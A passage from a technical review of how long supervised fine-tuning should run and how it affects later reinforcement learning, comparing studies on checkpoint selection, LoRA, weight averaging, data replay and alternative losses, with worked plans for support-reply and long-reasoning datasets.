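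Adding up the learning rates is still a crude measure of the damage. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, different optimizers move the weights differently at the same rate, and the same change does more damage to a sharper base model. Comparing the loss on ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning is more direct, because the difference reflects both how far the weights moved and the curvature of the loss along their path.

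## Does long fine-tuning leave room for reinforcement learning?

Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding the good answers among those it samples. Long SFT tends to make these answers less varied, and if they are all the same, there is no better answer to reward. The checkpoint that scores best after SFT could therefore be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning.

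GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in most of the studies below, makes the problem easy to see. For each training problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each answer then gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

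If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. When the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains both correct and wrong ones with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this is 99 percent when p is 0.5, but only 15 percent when p is 0.98 or 0.02.

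Average accuracy can hide how little a model leaves for reinforcement learning to improve. In the earlier two-problem example from Chen and colleagues, the model that is always right on one problem and always wrong on the other is 50 percent accurate but never produces a mixed group. The model that solves each problem one time in ten is only 10 percent accurate, but 57 percent of its groups of eight would be mixed, so reinforcement learning would have much more to learn from.

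*EvoLM* found that reinforcement learning added less to models that had been through many epochs of SFT. A smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean the extra SFT did harm, because a model that already scores 80 percent can gain at most 20 points. The score after both stages is a better test than the gain from reinforcement learning alone.

### Harm within the first epoch

The most striking evidence of harm comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned the base model Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset, and saved checkpoints along the way. It then trained each checkpoint with GRPO on mathematics problems for up to 100 iterations. The table shows the results after both stages. AMC is a competition whose best entrants go on to AIME, and the average also covers three other sets of mathematics problems.

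| SFT updates | Approximate epochs | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 45.0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 26.9 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 18.1 | 34.4 |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 89.8 | 49.0 | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 21.6 | 34.0 |

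The average fell by 5 points after 20 updates and by nearly 11 after 200. At 200 updates, the model was only a quarter of the way through its first pass over the data, so repeated examples can't explain the drop. Between 1,000 and 4,000 updates, the model went through the data almost four more times, and the final average hardly changed. The results are therefore evidence against doing SFT on this dataset before reinforcement learning, but not against extra epochs specifically.

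Zeng and colleagues don't give the scores of these checkpoints before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether SFT lowered the starting point or made the model slower to improve. They also used the same reinforcement learning settings for every checkpoint, and those settings may have suited the base model best.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on about 15,000 short mathematics solutions from NuminaMath, the collection that lowered every score in Ren and colleagues' tests. The fine-tuned models started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the base model but levelled off at a lower accuracy, and 500 SFT updates did more harm than 100.

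When reinforcement learning started from the base model, the share of responses in which the model checked its work or went back to try another approach rose from nearly zero to about half, as labelled by GPT-4o. Both behaviours peaked lower when it started from a model that had been through SFT. The short solutions used for SFT had taught the model to go straight to an answer, and reinforcement learning can't reward checking if the model never tries it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that long chain-of-thought data might be a better starting point.

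### The best model after SFT is often not the best in the end

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested that kind of data on a much larger scale, using over a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics solutions written by reasoning models, varying the number of examples and epochs. They then trained each model with GRPO for three epochs, repeated this stage at least four times and reported the best result. The final score is the average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each problem.

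Mistral's accuracy after SFT rose for up to four epochs, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two epochs of SFT. Before reinforcement learning, the model was more accurate with eight epochs of SFT than with two, but afterward it was less accurate. The effect was more extreme in Qwen3, where more SFT on the same data raised accuracy before reinforcement learning but lowered it afterward.

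In most of their experiments, training for two epochs on half the examples still beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. The advantage of repetition in long chain-of-thought training therefore remains after reinforcement learning, at least for two epochs.

In one set of comparisons on Llama, however, models trained on a smaller set of repeated examples were about 5 percent ahead on MATH-500 after SFT but about 6 percent behind after reinforcement learning. Some of these models were also trained with a higher learning rate, so repetition may not be the only cause.

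The choice of examples had a similar effect. Training on the shortest solutions raised accuracy faster than training on random ones, but led to a lower final score. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but gains little new reasoning from them. For Qwen3, only the longest solutions, or a mixture of the longest and shortest, improved the final score over reinforcement learning alone. Other SFT data lowered it.

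The token limit complicates the comparison. All training and testing used a maximum of about 8,000 tokens, but models trained on long reasoning often write more. A model that reasoned well but exceeded the limit would have scored lower because its answers were unfinished.

### Predicting the final score

A single run of reinforcement learning in this study took up to five days, so it would be useful to know in advance which SFT checkpoint to choose. Kang and colleagues compared three predictors: single-attempt accuracy after SFT, validation loss, and pass@64, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. To estimate pass@64, they sampled n = 256 answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k = 64 would include at least one:

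pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A problem with four correct answers in 256 adds only 0.016 to single-attempt accuracy but 0.69 to pass@64, before averaging over problems. Pass@64 therefore gives much more credit for problems that the model seldom solves but could learn from.

The table shows how well each predictor ranked the models by their final scores, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

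| Model | What varied during SFT | Single-attempt accuracy | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Examples and epochs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Examples and epochs | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | Choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows have no validation loss because each dataset has its own validation examples, and some datasets are harder to predict than others.

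These results make a rising validation loss useful to track before reinforcement learning, though it was not useful when single-attempt accuracy was the only goal. It may mean that the model has stopped producing the alternative answers that reinforcement learning needs. Kang and colleagues recommend first discarding any checkpoint that has both lower accuracy and higher loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

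The evidence for these predictors is limited. Although the project trained hundreds of models, each row of the table rests on only 10 to 17 SFT models. Predicting the score is also harder than predicting the ranking. For Mistral with varying examples and epochs, Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the models and used it to predict the other half. Validation loss accounted for 79 percent of the variation in final scores, pass@64 for 57 percent and single-attempt accuracy for 29 percent, but all three figures changed a lot depending on how the models were split. These tests exclude the Qwen3 results, and the study covers only mathematics and GRPO.

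### When near-perfect memorization does no harm

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found no harm from continuing SFT until the model had almost perfectly memorized its training data. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented biographies and taught it two skills separately: recalling facts from the biographies and using new facts given in the prompt. They then used GRPO to train it on questions that need both skills. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new editor, and the model would have to recall who her business partner is.

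They started reinforcement learning from four SFT checkpoints:

| SFT updates | Training loss | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | Poor on all tests |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | Much better |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | Best |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | About the same as at 3,000 |

Too little SFT hurt the final result here, while continuing until the loss was almost zero made no difference. The model's uncertainty on the combined questions, measured by the entropy of its predictions, fell by 45 percent between the last two checkpoints, and this didn't hurt the final result either.

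This is partly because the task involves memorization. A model can't combine a fact with anything until it has stored it, and Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts late in SFT. A model that already knows the mathematics it needs may not benefit from such a low loss.

The questions also changed between the two stages. After SFT, the model had memorized answers about single skills but solved only about a quarter to a third of the combined questions, so many of its groups of answers probably contained both right and wrong ones. When Cheng and colleagues used combined questions for SFT as well, reinforcement learning added much less. The table shows accuracy on three kinds of combined question, depending on whether the model had trained on the same chain of relations (such as "business partner, then occupation").

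| Training | Familiar chains (%) | New chains of familiar relations (%) | Chains with an unfamiliar relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on separate skills | 26.8 | 26.9 | 22.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 82.0 | 66.7 | 50.5 |
| SFT on combined questions | 71.9 | 60.2 | 26.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 79.3 | 67.4 | 33.1 |

A higher starting score could explain the smaller gains in the first two columns, but not in the last one, where both models started at a similar level. In that column, the advantage of separate skills persisted across three training runs with different random seeds.

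Models needed both skills to improve much with reinforcement learning. Those that had learned only one improved little, as did models trained on a small number of combined questions until their accuracy matched the starting accuracy of the model with both skills. As in the mathematics experiments, accuracy after SFT was a poor predictor of how much reinforcement learning could improve a model.

Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning created a new ability, because the model trained on separate skills scored well below its reinforcement-learning version even with 512 attempts per question. But SFT on a mixture of separate and combined questions reached 43.3 percent on unfamiliar relations, and reinforcement learning reached 50.9 percent in the same tests. Much of the benefit can therefore come from the right mixture of data.

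The checkpoint study itself is small. It used four checkpoints of one model on artificial data, and the results appear only as a graph.

### Reinforcement learning as a repair

If SFT has damaged a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks, reinforcement learning may undo some of the damage. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Chu and colleagues' card game, where the OOD test changes the values of the face cards. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and applied PPO, another reinforcement learning method, to checkpoints throughout the run. During fine-tuning, OOD accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140 and then fell. PPO recovered some of the loss, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and accuracy generally didn't exceed the early peak.

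They repeated the sweep on Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The table gives half of the sixteen checkpoints.

| SFT checkpoint | Original rule, before reinforcement learning (%) | Changed rule, before (%) | Changed rule, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 300 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,000 | 49.6 | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
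| 1,400 | 64.1 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

Each score comes from 234 sets of cards and has a standard error of about 2 points, so few of the individual changes are convincing. The pattern across checkpoints is much harder to attribute to chance. Reinforcement learning lowered OOD accuracy when it started from any of the first three checkpoints, raised it from all eight checkpoints from 400 to 1,100, and lowered it from all five after that. Its best result, 19.7 percent, only matched the accuracy of the earliest SFT checkpoint.

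Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the balance of rewards. An early model rarely succeeds and a late one rarely fails, so neither gets a useful mix. For Llama, they put the useful range at 40 to 80 percent accuracy under the original rule. The Qwen results don't fit this well, because recovery began at about 32 percent accuracy and ended before 61 percent. If all problems were equally hard, a model with 33 percent accuracy would produce as many groups with mixed rewards as one with 67 percent, yet reinforcement learning helped the first and harmed the second.

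The late model may always solve some deals and never solve others. It would then lack mixed groups, which its average accuracy would not show. Or reinforcement learning may have strengthened the wrong habit, since it rewarded answers under the original rule.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage on problems with several correct answers. If the task is to make 24 from the cards 1, 3, 6 and 10, both (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) and (10 × 3) − (6 × 1) are correct. If the training response contains the first formula, SFT lowers the probability of the second, even though it is just as good. Reinforcement learning rewards either formula, so it can restore solutions that SFT had made less likely.

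Jin and colleagues looked for the change inside the model by splitting each weight matrix into directions and their strengths. Restoring the old directions affected accuracy much more than restoring the old strengths, which hardly affected it. They report that forgetting and recovery correlate with rotations of these directions, but acknowledge that this isn't a complete causal explanation. The strengths had barely changed to begin with, so restoring all the directions is almost the same as restoring the original weights. We therefore learn little from this result about why the model forgot or recovered.

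### Does the repair work outside a card game?

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on Open-R1, a public set of reasoning solutions, and then trained them on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They averaged the scores on six OOD tests, including GPQA, IFEval and a safety test. The 7B model's average fell from 55.3 to 51.1 percent during SFT and recovered to 54.6 during DAPO, while the 3B model's fell from 46.4 to 42.0 and recovered to 43.6.

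The paper compares these results with the "best" earlier SFT checkpoint, but the scores listed for that checkpoint match those of the models before any SFT, so this experiment has no early peak like the one in the card game. SFT lowered the average score, and reinforcement learning recovered about 85 percent of the drop in the 7B model and 36 percent in the 3B model.

The starting checkpoint again mattered for the 3B model. On average across the four OOD tests with published scores at each checkpoint, reinforcement learning added 2.2 points when it started from checkpoint 600 and 1.2 points from checkpoint 1,400. It made almost no difference from checkpoints 200 and 1,800, and lowered the average by 2.0 points from checkpoint 2,400.

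Skipping SFT gave an even worse result. After 400 updates of GRPO without SFT, the 7B model's GPQA score fell from 33.9 to 15.2 percent and its safety score from 74.5 to 6.5. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model lacked the skill to benefit from reinforcement learning. But its mathematics scores held steady or rose, and its GPQA score was below chance, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers on other tests. Zeng and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B without SFT, and its GPQA score rose from 23.7 to 29.8 percent, so differences in the training setup must have caused at least some of the decline that Jin and colleagues saw.

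### What separates the cases

SFT harms later reinforcement learning most when it removes the variety in a model's answers that reinforcement learning relies on. The amount of SFT matters less here than whether both stages use the same kind of problem. The biography model memorized its SFT data almost perfectly but still gave varied answers to the new questions. A model fine-tuned repeatedly on mathematics solutions is more likely to have settled on one approach before reinforcement learning on mathematics problems begins.

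A model also needs to succeed sometimes to learn from reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues found that the older Mistral-7B broke down when they started reinforcement learning on hard problems, because it almost never earned a reward. Such a model needs easier problems or more SFT. Rarely earning a reward probably also explains why the earliest checkpoints did badly in the biography and card-game experiments.

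Strong base models gain less from SFT. Mistral-Small-24B developed checking and backtracking through reinforcement learning alone, and Qwen3-4B improved only after SFT on data that included the longest solutions. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B benefited more from SFT on reasoning solutions, but too many epochs removed part of that benefit.

None of these studies adjusted reinforcement learning for a model that had been through long SFT. Harder problems would make an overconfident model fail more often and so produce more mixed groups. Larger groups would also make mixed groups more common. At a success rate of 98 percent, the chance of a mixed group rises from 15 percent with eight answers to 48 percent with 32. When Zeng and colleagues made this change for a base model, average accuracy after 100 updates was about 6 points higher. If the change helped a heavily fine-tuned model as much,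 some of the harm blamed on long SFT would come from using the same reinforcement learning settings for every checkpoint.

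## When should fine-tuning stop?

A developer who has trained a model for one, two, four and eight epochs has to choose one of the four results. The run with the lowest validation loss may not have the best task score, and the run with the best task score may have lost the most general ability. There are five main signals to compare:

| Signal | What it detects | What it misses | Where researchers tested it |
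|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | A badly chosen learning rate or batch size; growing overconfidence | Answers that stay good or improve while the loss rises | Four customer tasks (O'Neill and colleagues); long reasoning (Kopiczko and colleagues) |
| Training token accuracy | Memorization of the training responses | A decline that starts before or continues after full memorization | Long reasoning, three models (Kopiczko and colleagues only) |
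| Task score | Better or worse answers on the intended task | Small changes, lost variety, harm to other abilities | Customer tasks, mathematics, code and general instructions (several studies) |
| Response length | Unfinished answers early in training; a late decline | Wrong answers of normal length | Long reasoning, mainly one 14B model (Ren and colleagues only) |
| General-ability test | Loss of abilities outside the training task | Any ability the test doesn't cover | IFEval after customer training; MMLU and IFEval after long reasoning |

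### Choosing between runs by validation loss

O'Neill and colleagues found that, among one-epoch runs on the same task, models with lower validation loss tended to give answers that were judged better. The result comes from 224 runs of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The rank correlation between validation loss and judged quality was strongest for Qwen3-8B with LoRA (−0.88) and weakest for the same model with full fine-tuning (−0.38).

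When they split the results by task, the correlation had the same direction in 14 of 16 cases. Each of the two exceptions had only eight runs, with very similar losses. The sweep included learning rates far from the best one, so part of the correlation may come from separating poor runs from good ones, which is easier than choosing between two good ones.

Loss predicted answer quality poorly across model families. O'Neill and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models before any fine-tuning. Within each family, models with lower loss gave better answers on every task, but the correlation between loss and score was only −0.35 when they pooled the two families. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but scored worse.

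One likely reason is that the model families split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 120 nats on the same reply. If one tokenizer splits the reply into 100 tokens and the other into 120, the losses per token are 1.2 and 1.0, although both models predict the reply equally well.

They also tested flatness, measured by the average squared size of the gradient for tokens that the model itself generates. Among runs with similar loss, flatness didn't reliably predict which gave better answers. But flatter checkpoints tended to be better at general instruction-following. Across eight checkpoints trained with two optimizers, the rank correlation between this measure and IFEval accuracy was −0.71, compared with −0.36 for validation loss. Eight checkpoints is a very small sample, and a developer can measure IFEval accuracy directly.

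### Noise and blind spots

The task score measures what the developer wants, but it is noisy. If four checkpoints all had a true pass rate of 80 percent and independent errors, the highest score on 200 test cases would average about 3 points above the true rate. A developer should therefore grade the chosen checkpoint again on new cases before reporting its score.

Measuring training token accuracy takes little compute, and Kopiczko and colleagues needed only a fixed sample of 200 training examples. But accuracy can't change once the model has fully memorized the training data, so it didn't reflect Qwen3-4B's further decline at high epoch counts.

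A general-ability test can mislead developers about when to stop fine-tuning. In Ren and colleagues' long-reasoning run, a developer who stopped at the first drop in IFEval accuracy would have kept one of the worst checkpoints. IFEval accuracy later recovered despite a lasting loss of safety, so a developer who cares about safety needs to test it separately.

### LoRA

LoRA can change each weight matrix along only a few directions, which might protect old abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned models but also learned less of the new task.

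*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it trained BERT, an older and much smaller model that classifies text, on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy across the tasks was lower, at 59.5 percent compared with 64.5 percent for full fine-tuning.

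O'Neill and colleagues found no such protection in 8B language models. Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning lost similar amounts of IFEval accuracy as epochs increased, while LoRA did as well or better on the trained task. The limit on rank probably restricted the LoRA models very little, since reducing the rank from 64 to 8 in one-epoch tests raised validation loss by at most 0.010 nats.

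The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the 2024 result when it used only the learning rate at which each method learned best. When it compared a range of rates, there was always a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned more and forgotten less than LoRA. The published comparison uses GPT-2, a small older model, and fine-tunes it with the same optimizer used in pretraining.

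How much a model forgets also depends on the type of adapter, so training few weights is not enough to prevent forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five related methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. PiSSA, one of the five, caused the most in all 39 comparisons that held the model, capacity and learning rate fixed.

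Ordinary LoRA can still forget a good deal. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reduced the loss of earlier abilities by about 4 points with a penalty on changes likely to harm them. Whether LoRA or full fine-tuning does better on the new task also varies. Harada and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did better on mathematics, while LoRA had a small average advantage on open-ended questions. LoRA is worth using because it needs fewer computing resources, but general abilities still need watching.

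### Averaging the base and fine-tuned models

A developer can undo part of a fine-tuning run without any more training, by moving every weight some of the way back to its original value:

averaged weights = (1 − τ) × base weights + τ × fine-tuned weights

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this can improve performance even on the new task. In their account, it balances the base model's high bias, which comes from lacking what the new task requires, against the fine-tuned model's high variance, which comes from also fitting random features of its training examples.

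A model with a single weight shows how the balance works. Suppose the new task requires the weight to rise by d, but noise in the examples makes fine-tuning raise it by d plus a random error with variance v. After averaging, the expected squared error on the new task is

(1 − τ)²d² + τ²v

If d is 2 and v is 1, the base model's error is 4 and the fine-tuned model's is 1. Averaging them with τ = 0.8 gives an error of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, lower than either. If the base weight was exactly right for the old task, averaging also reduces the expected error on that task from the fine-tuned model's 5 to 3.2.

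Hao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression with more parameters than examples. They also consider a penalty for moving away from the base weights, which balances the same two errors during training. They describe averaging as more effective, but their theorem guarantees a further gain from averaging on the new task only when the penalty is weaker than ideal.

Three base models were trained for one epoch on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and tested on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

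| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on large weights | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Penalty on large weights, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance from base weights | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Penalty on distance from base weights, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging added between 0.07 and 0.29 points to each penalized model's score. Five runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.06, so the smallest gain could be chance. Every averaged model in the table also had a penalty, so the table can't show the effect of averaging alone. A separate LoRA experiment on Llama-3-8B comes closest to testing that. Averaging raised its MT-Bench score from 5.83 to 5.99 and hardly changed accuracy on MMLU and commonsense questions.

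These results don't show whether averaging can restore a model's performance after many epochs, because the averaged models had trained for only one. Hao and colleagues did find that ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly lowered MT-Bench scores quickly as epochs increased. This seems to conflict with the stable judged scores on customer tasks, but MT-Bench may partly measure general ability, since its conversations don't come from Dolly.

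### Replaying general data

Replay mixes general text or instructions into the fine-tuning data, so that some updates still support old abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in base and instruction-tuned models, and allows a high learning rate without much forgetting. If the original data are unavailable, the model can generate similar text before fine-tuning. Replay can't remove all forgetting, because a model with limited capacity can't always fit both old and new data.

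Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They first tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the comparison fair. The best amount of replay lowered validation loss on all three kinds of data. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much fine-tuning data to reach the same loss.

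Replay helped most when the model had seen little of the new kind of data in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved three-quarters of that data into pretraining, replay no longer helped. Including specialist data in pretraining may have benefits of its own, since *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that replay didn't make up for leaving it out.

Kotha and Liang's tests on larger models matter because they measured accuracy, and validation loss can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. Adding general instruction data improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent. In a separate test, replaying web-like text while training on Basque improved its accuracy on Basque questions by 2 percent. If a fifth of the updates use replayed data, training on the same new data takes 25 percent longer.

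### Changing the loss

Fine-tuning can also continue for longer if the loss pushes the model less strongly towards certainty. Different losses weaken this push on different tokens. The table shows how strongly one update raises the score of a training token with current probability p. For the weighted loss, 1 − p is treated as a fixed weight.

| Current probability | Ordinary loss, −log p | Ordinary loss × (1 − p) | Loss of −p |
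|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

Multiplying the loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the target token, nearly stops training from raising p further once it is high. This change limited perplexity in Ruan and colleagues' ten-epoch run without lowering accuracy. A loss of −p instead weakens training on tokens with low p, so it preserves the model's existing predictions.

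Which loss works better depends on how much the model already knows. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared losses on 8 models and 27 benchmarks. Losses such as −p did better where the base model was already strong, while the ordinary loss did better where the model was weak. A plausible reason is that when a model knows a subject well, a token it finds unlikely is often just another author's wording, but when the subject is unfamiliar, that token may be what the model needs to learn.

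Simply rewarding uncertainty doesn't work as well. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added such a reward at every token. The model's predictions became less certain, but it didn't solve more problems when given 32 attempts at each. Many tokens in a calculation have only one correct value, and making the model less sure of them can only cause errors. *SED-SFT* (2026) therefore encourages variety only at tokens where there is more than one reasonable way to continue the reasoning.

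In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) use the base model to decide which alternatives to keep. At each position, their method penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the base model's most likely tokens, excluding the training token. If the base model gave "thus" four times the probability of "hence", the fine-tuned model should keep that ratio even when the training response uses "so". They report better overall results than ordinary SFT, with a good balance between single-attempt accuracy and success over several attempts. The penalty alone wouldn't stop the probability of "so" from approaching 1, because the probabilities of "thus" and "hence" could both shrink while their ratio stayed the same.

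### A plan for 5,000 short answers

Suppose a company has 5,000 support replies of about 200 tokens each and wants to fine-tune an instruction-tuned 8B model with LoRA. It could start with three one-epoch runs at different learning rates, including 10⁻³, and choose the rate with the lowest validation loss. It would then train separate two-epoch and four-epoch models at that rate, each with its own full decay schedule. With a batch size of 16, the five runs take about 2,800 updates in total.

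To choose between one, two and four epochs, the company should compare the models' task scores on at least 200 held-out cases and run IFEval on each model and on the original. With 200 cases, a pass rate near 80 percent and independent errors, the difference between two task scores has a standard error of about 4 points. A 3-point lead could therefore be due to chance, and a four-epoch model with that lead is a poor choice if it has lost 15 points on IFEval, unless the company is sure its instructions will never change. A short run is also preferable if the training replies contain many facts the model doesn't know.

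If even the best model has lost too much general ability, averaging is the easiest remedy, because the company can test several values of τ on a model it already has. After that, it could start a new run with general instructions mixed into the training data. If the company relies on the model's confidence to decide which replies need human review, it should give more weight to validation loss.

The expectation that one or two epochs will be enough is based mainly on the study by O'Neill and colleagues. The judge in that study was also used to help shape the training data, so the company's own task scores should count for more.

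### A plan for 1,000 long reasoning traces

Suppose a developer has 1,000 correct mathematics solutions of up to 10,000 tokens and an 8B base model. Separate runs of 8 and 16 epochs are a sensible start, with a 32-epoch run added if training token accuracy is still rising at 16. A batch size of 32 would give only 250 updates in eight epochs, so a smaller batch is probably safer. The developer should also choose the learning rate from eight-epoch runs, because a one-epoch model may still be in the early dip.

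The most useful early signal is the share of answers the model finishes. While many answers still hit the token limit, the task score mostly measures how often the model fails to finish, and training should continue. Once answer length has stabilized, the developer can compare task scores, using several attempts per problem and more than one test. With a single attempt at each of one year's AIME problems, the standard error is about 9 points when accuracy is 40 percent.

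Training should stop when the task score stops improving, or when response length starts to rise again as scores fall. When token accuracy reaches 96 to 98 percent, the best checkpoint is probably near. Validation loss shouldn't be used to choose the number of epochs unless reinforcement learning will follow. The final model needs a safety test as well as IFEval.

Two studies support the choice of eight or more epochs. In the closest match to this case, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on 800 solutions from the stronger teacher, and it gained about 5 points between 8 and 32 epochs. The token accuracy range comes only from that study, and the late rise in response length only from Ren and colleagues. A much smaller model may not benefit, and may learn better from short worked solutions.

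The plans differ because the models still have different things to learn after one epoch. The support model can probably write a complete reply by then, so more passes mainly increase its certainty and risk damaging its existing abilities. The reasoning model may not yet finish its answers. For responses of one or two thousand tokens, which fall between these cases, a developer could train for one epoch and count the unfinished answers. If there are many, the longer plan is the better starting point, although no study has tested this rule.
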